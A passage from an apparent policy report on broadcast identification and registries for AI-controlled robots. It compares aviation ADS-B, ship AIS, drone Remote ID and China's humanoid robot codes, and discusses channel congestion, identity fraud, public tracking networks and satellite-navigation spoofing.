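The system has ways to cope before that point. A station treats slots reserved by ships more than 120 nautical miles away as free. Some transmitters for smaller boats also report less often after four consecutive minutes with fewer than half the slots free, and return to normal once at least 65 percent are free. ITU thus lets large ships keep their update rates by reducing those of smaller boats. A robot scheme could make a similar choice, for example by having parked robots report less often than moving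 ones.

Drones transmit in licence-free bands, which they share with headphones, routers and phones. They have no transmission schedule and no channel of their own.

### A crowded street

Suppose delivery robots used Remote ID's Bluetooth 4 messages. If packets start at random, a packet that lasts *t* seconds avoids overlapping another only if no other packet starts in the *t* seconds before it or while it is being sent, a window of 2*t* seconds. If the robots together send *r* packets a second, an average of 2*rt* will start in that window, and the chance that none does is about exp(−2*rt*).

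The calculation below assumes that:

- every robot is within range of the same phone, and any overlap destroys both packets;
- each packet lasts 0.376 milliseconds, the time a full Bluetooth 4 packet of 47 bytes takes at one million bits a second;
- each robot sends four messages a second on the channel in question, one each for its identifier, its position, its control station and its operator.

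An AI identifier of up to 25 bytes adds a fifth message each second. The last column covers the case where each robot instead broadcasts a 200-byte description of its AI every second, which adds at least eight messages.

| Robots in range | Four messages each | With an AI identifier | With a 200-byte AI description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 96% | 91% |
| 100 | 74% | 69% | 41% |
| 500 | 22% | 15% | 1% |

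These are the chances that any one packet gets through. For 100 robots, *r* is 400 packets a second, so 2*rt* is 0.30 and the chance is 74 percent.

The AI identifier has little effect with 10 robots and a moderate effect with 100. With 500, the channel is already congested, and adding the identifier causes the loss of almost a third of the packets that would otherwise have got through. A bystander would notice a delay, because the chance of receiving at least one position from a particular robot within ten seconds falls from 92 percent to 81 percent.

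Sending some messages less often would free more airtime than the identifier uses. If the 500 robots sent their positions every second but all their other messages, including the AI identifier, every three seconds, as the drone standard allows for unchanging data, 42 percent of packets would survive. That is nearly double the 22 percent in the table, even though the robots would be sending more information. The FAA requires drones to send everything every second, which may be reasonable for a drone that is visible only briefly, but a pavement robot moves at walking pace and would usually stay in view longer.

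Having robots take turns transmitting, as ships do with AIS, would help even more. If each of 500 robots sent the original four messages, they would need only 0.75 seconds of airtime per second, and five messages each would need 0.94 seconds, so a perfect schedule could fit them all in. But robots cannot reserve slots in a band they share with other people's devices, such as headphones. They would need their own channel, which ordinary phones might not be able to receive.

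The same formula supports the FAA's decision to keep most drones off ADS-B. With 500 aircraft in range, each sending 4.2 messages a second, about 60 percent of messages would arrive without overlapping another. If 5,000 drones transmitted at that rate, fewer than 1 percent would. Neither figure accounts for replies to radar on the same frequency.

The model is crude. It underestimates reception from nearby robots, because a receiver can often read the stronger of two overlapping signals, and the robot blocking someone's way is usually the closest. Bluetooth also repeats these packets on three channels, which gives a phone more than one chance to receive them. But the model overestimates reception by leaving out all other Bluetooth and Wi-Fi traffic and by assuming that the phone is always listening on the right channel, although phones often scan only part of the time to save power. The percentages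 are therefore poor forecasts for a real street, but comparisons between columns are more reliable because most of these errors affect every column.

Newer radio modes can bundle messages, so an AI identifier would lengthen one packet instead of adding another. However, the long-range mode of Bluetooth 5 takes eight times as long as Bluetooth 4 to send each bit, so 25 extra bytes would add 1.6 milliseconds, more than the time it takes to send four whole Bluetooth 4 packets.

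### What would fit, and what needs a pointer

The most useful fact about the controller is its type, which also takes the least data to transmit. Two bits can distinguish four states, such as a human beside the machine, a remote human, on-board software and "unknown". These bits belong in the position message, which is sent most often, so that receivers can detect a handover within about a second. Two more bytes could count the seconds since the last handover, up to about 18 hours.

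A short pointer to a record about the AI would also fit. Four bytes can distinguish about 4.3 billion records, and eight bytes would leave room for many more. With an eight-byte pointer, the state, handover time and pointer would need only 11 bytes in total. AIS could also carry the pointer, because ITU allows 12 bytes in a one-slot message for special applications, and two of those bytes identify the application.

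Text is harder to fit. At one byte per character, China's 29-character robot codes are too long for a 25-byte message, though a code using only letters and digits could be packed into 19 bytes. The names of the companies involved, the software version in words, the permit conditions, the test results and a contact address would have to go in the record. Most of these change rarely, and a bystander can wait a few seconds for them.

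A pointer is useless to somebody who cannot look it up, which is another reason to put the controller's state in the broadcast itself. Card and colleagues note that the FAA chose broadcasting partly because remote and rural areas may lack reliable internet access, and the same can be true of an underground car park. The record also has to keep its old versions. If a robot knocks somebody over on Tuesday and the company replaces the model on Wednesday, the pointer that a phone saved on Tuesday must still identify the model that was running then.

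## From a transmitted number to a responsible person

Aviation, shipping and drone regulators each issue identifiers and link them to people in their own way. Aircraft and ship owners who want to stay hidden have found several ways to break that link.

### Who issues the numbers

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, allots blocks of 24-bit aircraft addresses to countries. All the addresses in a block start with the same bits, as Singapore's *Allocation of 24-bit Aircraft Addresses* (2020) explains. In the largest blocks, the first 4 bits are the same, and the other 20 can distinguish 1,048,576 aircraft. In the smallest, the first 14 bits are the same, which leaves enough addresses for only 1,024 aircraft. A receiver can therefore work out the country from the address alone. US addresses, for instance, all begin with 1010.

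The national aviation authority then gives each suitably equipped aircraft on its register a unique address. Some aircraft have flown with the wrong address. To make this rarer, an amendment from ICAO (2024) has countries assign the address during registration. ICAO also noted that some countries with small blocks were running short of addresses. A country can ask for more only after using at least 75 percent of its allocation. Robots will probably be unevenly spread across countries too, so a scheme for them would need either very large national blocks or none.

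If an aircraft moves to another country's register, the new country assigns it an address from its own block, according to the reference page *24-bit Aircraft Address*. The address therefore identifies a register entry more than an airframe. To follow an aircraft through a sale abroad, an investigator needs the manufacturer's serial number, which the aircraft doesn't broadcast.

Ships have two identification numbers. The country whose flag a ship flies assigns the nine-digit number in every AIS message, and the first three digits normally indicate that country. A ship that changes flag gets a new nine-digit number. The seven-digit IMO number stays with the hull from construction to scrapping, even if the ship's name, owner or flag changes. AIS equipment sends the IMO number only in a longer, less frequent message, so a receiver may at first have only the nine-digit number.

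With drones, the manufacturer issues the number. The usual format has four characters for the maker, one for the length of the rest, and up to 15 for the individual drone, so it fits the 20 bytes that Remote ID allows. If an owner sells the drone and neither party updates the registry, the number is still linked to the seller. Some US drones have no record because hobbyists do not have to register those that weigh 0.55 pounds or less.

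| Identifier | Who issues it | What it belongs to | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft address | The country of registration | An entry on a national register | When the aircraft moves to another country's register |
| Ship's radio number | The flag country | A ship under that flag | When the ship changes flag |
| IMO number | A company that works for the IMO | A hull | Never |
| Drone serial number | The manufacturer | A drone or an add-on module | Never, though its owner can change |

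A robot would probably need two numbers, as ships do. An investigator could use a permanent number to trace the machine through every sale and refit, and a changeable one to find whoever is responsible for it now.

### Trusts, shell companies and flags of convenience

Even when the transmitted number is correct and the register is up to date, the registered name can be little help in finding the person responsible. US law generally lets only citizens, permanent residents and certain companies register an aircraft in the US. A foreign buyer can meet this requirement by transferring the title to an American trustee, who registers the aircraft as its legal owner while the buyer uses it. The register then shows the trustee's name. A shell company, which has no real business of its own, can similarly appear on the register in place of a buyer of any nationality.

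In March 2020 GAO reported that both arrangements could hide the people who ultimately own and control an aircraft. The FAA generally relied on applicants to certify their own eligibility and did not verify key information. GAO made 15 recommendations, including that the FAA collect and check information on owners and search its data for signs of fraud. The FAA agreed with all of them, but 12 were still open in April 2024.

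A register can list one company in place of many aircraft owners. Southern Aircraft Consultancy acts as a trustee for owners outside the United States. *FAA Orders Surrender Of Aircraft Registration Certificates Issued To Southern Aircraft Consultancy* (2026), published in January by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reported that the order might affect over 800 aircraft. Anyone who looked up one of those aircraft would presumably have found the consultancy's name.

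Trusts have lawful uses, and an investigator with legal powers can ask a trustee for the client's name. The arrangement is a bigger obstacle for a neighbour or a journalist, who can't compel an answer. Ordinary commercial leasing would create a similar problem with pavement robots. If a bank owned 500 of them and leased them to a delivery company, people using a register of owners would send every complaint to the bank.

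Shipping has taken this much further. Under a *flag of convenience*, an owner registers a ship in a country they have little connection to, often for lower taxes, cheaper crews or lighter rules. This is legal and very common. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registers. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag but does not define one. A search of the register often turns up a company whose only asset is that ship, with another company behind it in another country. The IMO has given shipping companies permanent numbers as well, but an owner can form a new company and get a new number.

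A ship with a *false flag* claims the registration of a country that has never registered it or no longer does. Some owners just make the claim, and others buy certificates from fraudulent registries that no government has authorised. The ship's broadcast can look identical to that of a ship under a flag of convenience, because anyone who can program the equipment can enter a number that starts with Liberia's digits. Only Liberia's register can show that the ship isn't on it. A falsely flagged ship has no flag government that could act against it, whereas a ship under a flag of convenience does, even if that government rarely acts.

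The same thing could happen with robots if a city accepted registrations from anywhere, because operators would have a reason to pick the registry that required the least information. A city could avoid most of this problem by requiring a local company to accept responsibility for each robot, whoever owns it.

### Live ships with dead ships' numbers

A ship's IMO number stays the same when its flag or name changes, so people who want to hide a ship have started to falsify the number too. *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (Lloyd's List Intelligence, 2026) lists four kinds of false number used by tankers that move sanctioned oil: the number of a scrapped tanker, the number of a tanker still in service, an invented number and, more recently, the number of a ship still under construction. Lloyd's List Intelligence sells tools for detecting false numbers and gives no count of ships for any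 of the four kinds, so the list is better evidence that each is used than of how often.

Inventing a number is the crudest method, because the last digit of an IMO number is a check on the other six. To test 9074729, multiply the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and add the results:

9×7 + 0×6 + 7×5 + 4×4 + 7×3 + 2×2 = 139

The sum and the number both end in 9, so the number passes. A number made up at random has a one in ten chance of passing. A forger can calculate the right digit, but a search for the number will still find no ship.

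A scrapped tanker's number passes the check-digit test and is linked to a real name, builder and voyage history. A buyer or insurer who checks it against a sanctions list may find nothing wrong. They will detect the reuse only if the database lists the ship as scrapped and they look at that entry. Numbers from ships under construction are attractive for similar reasons. They are genuine and have no bad history, and no other ship is transmitting them yet.

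A registry therefore has to record when each machine enters and leaves service, and make both dates easy to check. This matters more for robots than for ships, because there will be far more robots and they won't last as long. After ten years, a registry of delivery robots could easily list more retired robots than working ones, and someone could plausibly use the identity of any retired robot.

### What US police could find out about a drone

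False flags are not a problem with American drones, and the owners' details are in a single federal database, but those details were hard to get. GAO examined this problem in an audit that ran from July 2022 to June 2024. It reviewed the FAA's rules, plans and guidance, and interviewed federal officials and 23 police and drone groups. GAO chose the groups mainly because they sat on FAA advisory committees or others in the field recommended them, so they do not represent American police as a whole. They probably knew more about Remote ID than the average department.

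Yet the tribal, state and local agencies knew little about Remote ID, and they told GAO that the FAA had given them no information on how to use it. Federal officials knew more, and those at the Justice and Homeland Security departments could describe using it to find drone operators at a major sporting event.

An officer who had picked up a drone's number had to send it to one of the FAA's law enforcement liaison agents, who checked the registry. In January 2024 there were 25 of these agents for the whole country, and they also worked on drug smuggling. By the FAA's figures, the US fleet had about 2.4 million drones at the end of 2022, or roughly 97,000 per agent. Agents typically replied within 48 hours, but a small drone would have landed long before then. All seven police agencies that discussed this with GAO said that going through an agent would significantly delay a response. One big-city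 department had assumed it could search the registry directly once the rule took effect.

Part of the problem was legal, because until September 2023 the FAA's privacy notice generally let it share owners' details with police only for the FAA's own enforcement work. Eight days before drone operators had to comply with Remote ID, the agency widened this to cover any suspected breach of law that the police agency was responsible for investigating. The software was further behind. The FAA was building an interface to the registry, and Homeland Security was supposed to build the app that officers would use with it. But Homeland Security had no planning documents for the app, and the FAA could not begin testing without it.

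In January 2026, more than two years after the operating duty began, the FAA showed GAO that it had built the interface, called DiSCVR (Drone Information Safety, Compliance, Verification, and Reporting). Authorised users can retrieve a drone's registration, its compliance record and any permission to fly. Parts of Homeland Security can use it under a formal agreement.

The Justice Department chose not to take part and has no direct access to the FAA's drone data, even though its officials told GAO during the audit that Remote ID might help the FBI distinguish drones with a registered operator from those that might be used to commit a crime. Homeland Security's own app was due by the end of August 2025. GAO asked about it in January 2026 but had no answer when it last updated its page on the recommendation, which remains open.

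GAO closed its recommendation on helping local police because of the FAA's demonstration in March 2026. The demonstration is weak evidence that an officer on patrol can now identify a drone's owner while the drone is still in the air.

Police could make some use of Remote ID without the registry, because an officer can go to the control station or take-off point and talk to whoever is there. An AI-controlled robot may have nobody nearby, so police would have to rely on the registry to find the person responsible, and a 48-hour wait would matter more. The US experience suggests that police should have access to the registry, and the legal authority and training to use it, before the duty to broadcast begins.

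### China's code for humanoid robots

China has started with the registry and left out the transmitter. Its 29-character code for humanoids has four parts, as 陈 (2026), in *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了*, reported for the Global Times:

| Part | Characters | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 2 | Where the robot comes from |
| Company | 4 | The manufacturer |
| Product | 6 | The model, its technical features and when it left the factory |
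| Serial number | 17 | The individual robot |

The country code shows the robot's origin, so unlike the country bits in an aircraft address, it stays the same if somebody exports the robot. The long serial number was a compromise. Dong Jian, a director at the institute that helped draft the standard, told 陈 that the hard part was compatibility and consensus, because the leading manufacturers already had their own codes. The committee consulted more than 50 of them and left room for companies to keep some of their existing numbering. By the launch in May 2026, robots of more than 200 models already had codes.

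The standard calls for a technical file listing each robot's main parameters, and for an entry in a product information system for every humanoid sold or used in China. The manufacturer must update the entry if it recalls the robot. According to 周, a repair company needs authorisation to replace a key part, and must then link the code to the robot again and retest it. Before a robot is recycled, its data must be wiped and every link to its code removed. The standard also bans refurbishing scrapped robots for resale. If companies follow these rules, a scrapped robot's code will be harder to reuse than a scrapped tanker's number.

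According to some reports, the platform records much more. The Next Web mentions joint wear and battery status. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* adds maintenance logs, the robot's "intelligence level" and the accuracy of its work, but takes this from a LinkedIn article. Neither 陈 nor 周, who both quote the people behind the standard, describes robots sending live data to the platform. Live reporting may be planned, or a few manufacturers may already do it.

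Accounts also differ on how binding the code is. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described a strict rule of "no code, no market access". But Guangming Daily reported in June that China had so far issued only group standards, which industry bodies publish and companies adopt voluntarily, and that mandatory standards were still being prepared. Guangming Daily's account fits better with what the government did next. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August the ministry published a draft guideline for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, and that identifiers and coding rules were among the subjects still to be standardised.

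The ministry's November draft would make codes compulsory. The national coding standard it cites is formally voluntary, but IT之家 points out that such a standard becomes binding in practice once an administrative rule refers to it. The draft also has sensible controls on spare numbers, which 中财网 summarises. A manufacturer could normally apply for no more codes than three times its previous year's output. It would have to file each code within 20 working days of putting it on a robot, and the platform would cancel any code from the previous year that was still unfiled on 31 January. If shipping had cancelled unused numbers this way, it would still have had to deal with ships under construction, whose numbers are in legitimate use.

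Neither the May standard nor the November draft, as reported, requires a robot to transmit anything, so the code is little use to someone who has just been knocked over by a robot that is moving away. A later rule could require robots to broadcast the digitally stored copy of the code. Guangming Daily reports that the committee also wants to speed up standards for electronic geofencing, which keeps a machine inside a set area and depends on knowing its location.

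### What a registry of AI-controlled machines would have to keep current

The duties in 中财网's summary of the draft all fall on manufacturers. That makes sense for a product recall, since a robot's manufacturer never changes, but it is less help to someone whose path a robot is blocking and who needs to reach whoever is running it that day. Yu Xiuming, whose institute helped to draft the May standard, told 陈 that responsibility is unclear when people interact with robots and when companies upgrade the algorithms or deal with accidents. A code that can be traced only to the manufacturer does not settle who is responsible in any of these cases.

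A registry for AI-controlled machines would need at least four further entries, and different people are in a position to keep each one up to date:

| Entry | What changes it | Who should report the change |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sale or repossession | The seller and the buyer |
| Operator | A new lease or contractor | The incoming operator, by accepting responsibility |
| Software supplier | A switch to another company's AI | The operator, with automatic confirmation from the robot |
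| Insurer | Renewal, cancellation or expiry | The insurer |

The right deadline depends on how often an entry changes. If people report each change *d* days late and changes come every *n* days on average, the entry is wrong for about *d/n* of the time, when *d* is much smaller than *n*. Suppose a registry allowed the 20 working days in China's draft, or about 28 days, and everyone used all of it. If a robot changed hands every three years, the owner's name would be wrong less than 3 percent of the time. If its operator changed every six months, the operator's name would be wrong about 15 percent of the time. If the supplier updated the AI every fortnight, a software version entry would always be out of date. A monthly deadline is good enough for changes of owner, but changes of operator should be reported within a day or so, and software versions have to be reported automatically.

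The operator is the most important of the four, because the operator is the one who can move the robot off the ramp. A simple rule would keep the old operator responsible until a new one accepts the robot in the registry. The old operator would then have a strong reason to report the change, and no robot would be left between two companies that each blame the other. The registered operator could still be a shell company, so registration should include a working contact and proof that the operator can pay for damage.

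Insurance provides that proof, and insurers also have a reason to keep their records accurate. British car insurers already enter their policies in a central database, and police can check a number plate against it at the roadside. An insurer that might have to pay for a robot's accidents would want to know who operates it and whose software it runs, and could refuse cover until the operator's entries were correct. This would probably catch more errors than a regulator's occasional inspections, at least among operators who buy insurance.

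## Who receives the signals and what the public does with them

A registry is useful only to someone who has received an identifier, and people can check a broadcast later only if a receiver within range recorded it. Thousands of volunteers record broadcasts from aircraft, and shore stations and satellites pick up those from ships, but hardly anyone runs a receiver on a city street.

### Rooftop aircraft receivers

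A home receiver consists of a small antenna, a radio and a cheap computer. It decodes each message, notes the time and uploads the result to an aggregator, a service that pools data from many receivers. The aggregator removes duplicates, joins the positions into a track and looks up the aircraft's 24-bit address to add details missing from the broadcast. Flightradar24, the best-known aggregator, has a database of about 1.2 million aircraft for these lookups, with their ages and serial numbers, according to *How Flightradar24 became aviation's most-watched screen as flights are disrupted* (De Kerchove Dexaerde, 2026).

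Flightradar24 began when two Swedes who ran a flight-price comparison site bought a pair of receivers out of curiosity and put an antenna on a Stockholm roof. By March 2026 it had around 58,000 receivers, and a few hundred people a day were applying to host one. Volunteers own most of the equipment. When the network passed 50,000 stations, Flightradar24 said it had supplied about 7,000 and users had built the rest. A rival, ADS-B Exchange, reports more than 25,000 active receivers. The two networks' figures partly overlap because one receiver can feed several sites.

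A receiver on the ground typically picks up aircraft within about 300 kilometres, which leaves gaps over oceans and deserts. Flightradar24 fills some of these gaps with data from a company that operates 66 satellites. Aircraft positions received by satellite can arrive up to 10 minutes late, so Flightradar24 shows them only when it has no ground coverage of a flight.

Aggregators also decide what to leave out. Aircraft owners can ask the FAA to limit the public display of their flights, and sites that use the FAA's data feed must comply. ADS-B Exchange displays every broadcast as received. So does FlyItalyADSB, a volunteer network with about 3,200 receivers, which also shows military aircraft. FlyItalyADSB says the non-profit tracking community broke up in 2023 after JETNET, a company backed by private equity, bought ADS-B Exchange, but FlyItalyADSB competes for the same volunteers and is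 not a neutral source. Volunteers who own their receivers can send the data elsewhere if they dislike what an aggregator does with it. This limits how much an aggregator can hide. A robot-tracking service that owned all its sensors would not face that limit.

### Shore stations and satellites

Near the coast, AIS reception works in much the same way. Port authorities, coastguards and hobbyists run shore stations, and ship-tracking sites pool the data. Placing an antenna higher greatly extends its range. An antenna on a 300-metre hill has a line of sight to a ship's antenna 30 metres above the water from up to about 80 kilometres away, twice the maximum line-of-sight distance between two such ships.

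Further out, only satellites and other ships can receive the signal. A satellite at an altitude of 600 kilometres has a view about 5,300 kilometres across, which causes a problem that the designers of AIS did not plan for. Ships avoid each other's time slots only when they are within radio range, so two ships a thousand kilometres apart may use the same slot. This causes no trouble at sea level, but their messages collide at the satellite. A satellite over a busy sea may have thousands of ships in view, and several hundred under way are enough to fill both channels. ITU has since added a shorter message for satellites, which large ships send every three minutes on two separate channels. It gives the position only to within about 200 metres, which is enough to follow a tanker across an ocean but not to work out who caused a collision.

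Patchy reception also makes it hard to tell why a signal has stopped arriving. Lo, Liu and colleagues, in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, examined AIS data from ships near Gdynia in Poland, where interference from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad affects satellite navigation. When a ship's positions stopped arriving, they had to work out whether its navigation had failed or the shore station had lost its signal. They checked whether other kinds of message from the same ship were still getting through, and whether the station had received positions from that stretch of water at other times. Anyone who suspected that a robot had stopped broadcasting would need to make similar checks.

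### Phones on a city street

Observers are supposed to receive Remote ID broadcasts on their own phones. Free apps can do this, though phones differ in which of the permitted Bluetooth and Wi-Fi modes they let an app read. *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Architecture* (Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues, 2021) points out that people could "harvest" the broadcasts and put them online, as aircraft enthusiasts do with aircraft signals.

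No network that collects drone signals is nearly as large as the aviation networks. In a letter printed in GAO's *Remote ID Technology for Drones*, the Department of Homeland Security warned that even a finished police app would not deliver its full benefits without an extensive network of sensors. That network was still in early planning in May 2024.

The main obstacle is the small area that each short-range receiver covers. A receiver with a range of 300 kilometres covers a million times the area of one with a range of 300 metres. New York has a land area of about 780 square kilometres, so covering it would take at least 2,800 receivers with a range of 300 metres. If buildings cut the range to 100 metres, it would take about 25,000, as many as ADS-B Exchange has worldwide.

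Volunteers would also have less reason to take part. An aircraft enthusiast who puts up an antenna can see airliners from several countries, but an antenna for pavement robots would pick up only the few that pass the house. Phones could receive the signals instead, with little effort from their owners. Apple already uses passing iPhones to locate lost Bluetooth tags, and a phone company could collect robot identifiers in the same way. But that company would then have a map of every robot's movements and would decide who could see it.

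Complete coverage may not be necessary. Delivery robots tend to use the same pavements every day, so a residents' group with a dozen well-placed receivers could record most of the robots that cause trouble in its area.

### Broadcast or network

Network identification avoids the need for local receivers altogether. Card and colleagues describe how it works for drones:

1. The drone or its control station reports over the internet to a service provider.
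2. The provider tells a shared directory which blocks of airspace it has flights in, and when, but gives no details of the flights.
3. An observer's phone asks a display service what is flying in a particular area.
4. The display service finds the relevant providers through the directory, queries each of them and sends the observer a combined answer.

The technical standard defines one set of information for both methods, so a drone that uses both must report the same things each way.

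The FAA's advisory committee could not agree on whether drones should broadcast their identity or send it over the mobile phone network. Its members liked the network option because phone masts already existed and nobody would have to install equipment to listen for drones. The FAA proposed requiring both methods, but its 2021 rule kept only broadcasting.

The best argument for requiring drones to broadcast, rather than report over the internet, is that the rule is easier to enforce. If a drone stops broadcasting, its equipment has failed, whereas internet reports may stop because of poor mobile coverage, which the operator can't control. Broadcasting is also harder to disrupt on a large scale. Commenters feared that an attack on the network's service providers could ground hundreds or thousands of drones at once. Cost was another argument against internet reporting, as several commenters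 said that adding a drone to a mobile data plan typically cost $30 to $70 a month.

The FAA also refused to let operators choose between the methods, because it considered broadcasting fundamental to keeping the information accessible to the public. Some civil liberties groups agreed on this point. The American Civil Liberties Union told the agency that broadcasting was sufficient for public awareness. The privacy organisation EPIC had called for drones to broadcast to the public as early as 2015, according to its *FAA Announces Final Rule for Remote Drone ID* (2021).

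Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, thought the rule was bad for privacy. Its *Broadcast-Only Remote Identification of Drones May Have Unintended Consequences for American Consumers* argues that tracking an airliner reveals little about the people on board, but tracking a delivery drone can reveal who receives packages and when. A network service could identify the drone overhead without revealing its whole route or past flights, which only police with proper credentials and a reason to look could see. Aviation Today (2021) noted that the FAA had itself given privacy as a reason for dropping the network.

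Wing is right that flight histories are more sensitive than single sightings. Its case against broadcasting is weaker, because a neighbour can see a drone lower a parcel without a radio receiver. To record every delivery in a suburb from broadcasts, a stranger would need receivers all over it. If a network service were open to the public, they could query every street once a minute from another country, unless the service limited such requests. Wing's arrangement would also leave the full record with the companies that people might be complaining about.

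The firms that spoke to GAO instead objected to broadcasting because others can detect a drone only when it passes nearby. This seriously limits broadcasting's usefulness for traffic management. If two drones fly towards each other at 30 metres a second each, and can detect each other at 300 metres, they have five seconds to avoid a collision. A network could show the conflict minutes earlier. Even so, a commercial drone group told GAO that companies were generally unwilling to build a network system in addition to the compulsory broadcast. The extra equipment would add weight, reduce the payload and possibly interfere with the drone's other systems.

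European rules add a network service to broadcasting in some places. A country can designate airspace as "U-space", where digital services are used to manage drone traffic. Operators there must use a network identification service, according to the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The basic services in Italy's San Salvo U-space, for example, include network identification, but EUROCONTROL's *European Network of U-space Stakeholders* (2025) describes the area as about 307 square kilometres and essentially sparsely populated.

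FLARM's *EASA proposes U-space Light* says that the EU has only one U-space area and that it is limited. FLARM makes collision-warning equipment and has criticised the U-space design since 2021, so it has an interest in the system's failure. If its count is right, Europe has yet to show that network identification works above a crowded city.

Much of the cost argument against a network does not apply to pavement robots, because most already have a mobile data connection so that remote staff can help them. They also move slowly enough that people nearby do not need minutes of warning. A printed code on the robot could open a web page showing its current operator and controller. This would probably be the cheapest way to help someone who finds a robot blocking a wheelchair ramp. But the public would have to trust the company running the page to report this information honestly, and the code,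 like any label, would be useless from a distance.

### What outsiders have found out

The most common uses of public tracking are everyday ones. Chris Lomas, a commercial pilot, told De Kerchove Dexaerde that crews look up a late incoming aircraft to estimate their own delay, or check which runway an airport is using. Interest grows in a crisis. When the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, visits to Flightradar24 rose from the usual 5 million a day to about 20 million. These uses depend on live data, while outsiders' discoveries from the same broadcasts mostly do not.

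**Satellite-navigation interference.** One of the position-quality values in an aircraft's broadcast runs from 0 (bad) to 11 (good). If somebody jams satellite navigation, many aircraft in the same area report low values. If somebody transmits fake satellite signals, an airliner may appear to jump further than it could have flown. The website gpsjam.org was the first widely used public map of such interference, and a Stanford University group that includes Lo and Liu now runs another.

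Lo and colleagues found fake signals in places where nobody had publicly reported them before. In Myanmar, the signals began around August 2024. Six sites were active on 1 March 2025, and most made aircraft appear to fly in circles 60 to 400 metres across. The group suggests that the small circles were meant to confuse small commercial drones, which the junta's opponents tend to use. The fake signals continued after the earthquake of 28 March, when international rescue teams needed satellite navigation. The group also found fake signals near the India-Pakistan border.

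Regulators now use the same technique. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), ranks regions by the share of aircraft reporting poor position quality, and the airspace around Ankara ranked highest on 25 November. The agency also passes on advice from European safety analysts that airlines need not report jamming that had no effect on safety, because ADS-B data gives a more complete picture. Airlines should still report every case of fake signals. EASA does not say whose receivers supply its data, so it is unclear how much of the data comes from volunteers.

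The maps have gaps. Russia has few ground stations that share data, and detections near the India–Pakistan border stopped for a while in April and May 2025, probably because airliners were avoiding the fighting.

Broadcasting produced, as a side effect, a record that covers hundreds of airlines in a common format. The airlines had little reason to compile one for outsiders. A record released a week later would have served almost as well, because EASA averages its figures over 7 and 30 days and the Stanford group can study past dates.

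In June 2015 the Associated Press reported that it had traced at least 50 surveillance aircraft, registered to fake companies, to the FBI. The following year BuzzFeed News used Flightradar24 data to map about four months of flights by roughly 200 FBI and Homeland Security aircraft, many of which had circled over American cities. The aircraft register had concealed the operator, but the flight paths helped reveal it. The FBI confirmed that it used the aircraft but denied conducting mass surveillance. It is hard to identify any rule that changed as a result.

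The reporters needed a record of the flights that the FBI did not control, because the bureau had asked the Associated Press not to name the fake companies. The record did not have to be live. If only a robot's operator held its logs, journalists would have no such independent record.

When Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, tracking data helped move the search from China to the sea between Malaysia and Vietnam, according to De Kerchove Dexaerde. But the data showed only where the transponder had stopped transmitting. The aircraft had turned back and flown on for hours, and investigators later concluded from satellite signals that it had probably come down in the southern Indian Ocean.

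A year later, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps. Public data showed a long, steady descent, and Flightradar24 found a message indicating that somebody had reset the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to about 100. The message showed what the automation had been told to do, which is close to what a broadcast about an AI controller might offer. Investigators did not depend on it, because the onboard recorders were enough. The cockpit voice recorder had already revealed that the co-pilot was alone at the controls, and the flight data recorder, recovered nine days after the crash, confirmed the altitude setting. The broadcast gave the public part of the answer sooner, from a source that neither the airline nor the authorities controlled.

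Outsiders could use robot broadcasts in a similar way. A disability group could put receivers beside a few wheelchair ramps and measure how long each company's robots block them. If robotaxis broadcast whether a human or software was driving, a receiver at a busy junction could count how often a remote human took over the steering, though not how often one advised the software. That count would partly make up for the figures that companies refused to give Senator Markey.

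## False positions and false identities

Outsiders' records are only as good as the broadcasts behind them. An ordinary ADS-B or AIS message contains no proof of who sent it, and for drones such proof is optional, so most receivers will accept a well-made false message as readily as a true one. People have taken advantage of this in quite different ways, and news reports call nearly all of them "spoofing". To work out who deserves the blame, it helps to separate them by who is deceiving whom:

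| Kind of false broadcast | Who deceives | Who believes it first | What is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-navigation interference | An outsider who jams or imitates satellite signals | The machine itself | Position |
| False position | The machine's own operator | Anyone who receives the broadcast | Position |
| Borrowed identity | The operator of a different machine | Anyone who receives the broadcast | Identity |
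| False upload | An outsider with an internet connection | An aggregator and its users | Position, or the machine's existence |
| Phantom machine | An outsider with a transmitter | Receivers within range | The machine's existence |

### Honest ships in the wrong place

If somebody nearby transmits imitation satellite signals, a ship broadcasts a false position under its real identity, and nobody on board has lied.

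This happened on a large scale in the Persian Gulf after the war with Iran began in February 2026. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* reported that thousands of vessels experienced interference in the first two weeks. Supertankers appeared to circle over dry land, and container ships seemed to drift through a nuclear power plant. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, was confident that Iran was responsible, and suspected that the circles were the default pattern of some cheap equipment. The Stanford group that found small circles over Myanmar thought their size might have had a purpose, so the shape of a false track is uncertain evidence of what the sender wanted.

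On 15 March, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships in the region, gave a lower figure of several hundred ships with abnormal positions (JMIC 2026). It counted only commercial ships above 1,000 gross tonnage whose broadcasts implied speeds of more than 30 knots. The count would have missed ships whose false positions drifted slowly, which may explain much of the difference.

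Humphreys says that an experienced crew soon notices the problem and navigates by radar, binoculars and the shape of the shoreline instead. The greater danger is that other ships are broadcasting false positions. On an ordinary day 130 to 150 vessels pass through a strait that is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and a captain whose screen shows hundreds of ships circling in the wrong places can't use it to tell where any of them really is. JMIC told crews to check AIS against other sources and to plot positions by hand where necessary.

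Traffic through the strait fell to a handful of ships a day. This probably had less to do with the false positions than with the 20 incidents JMIC had recorded since the start of March, most of which were attacks on ships. JMIC warned that its traffic count came from AIS and so might miss ships that had lost their positions or switched off AIS.

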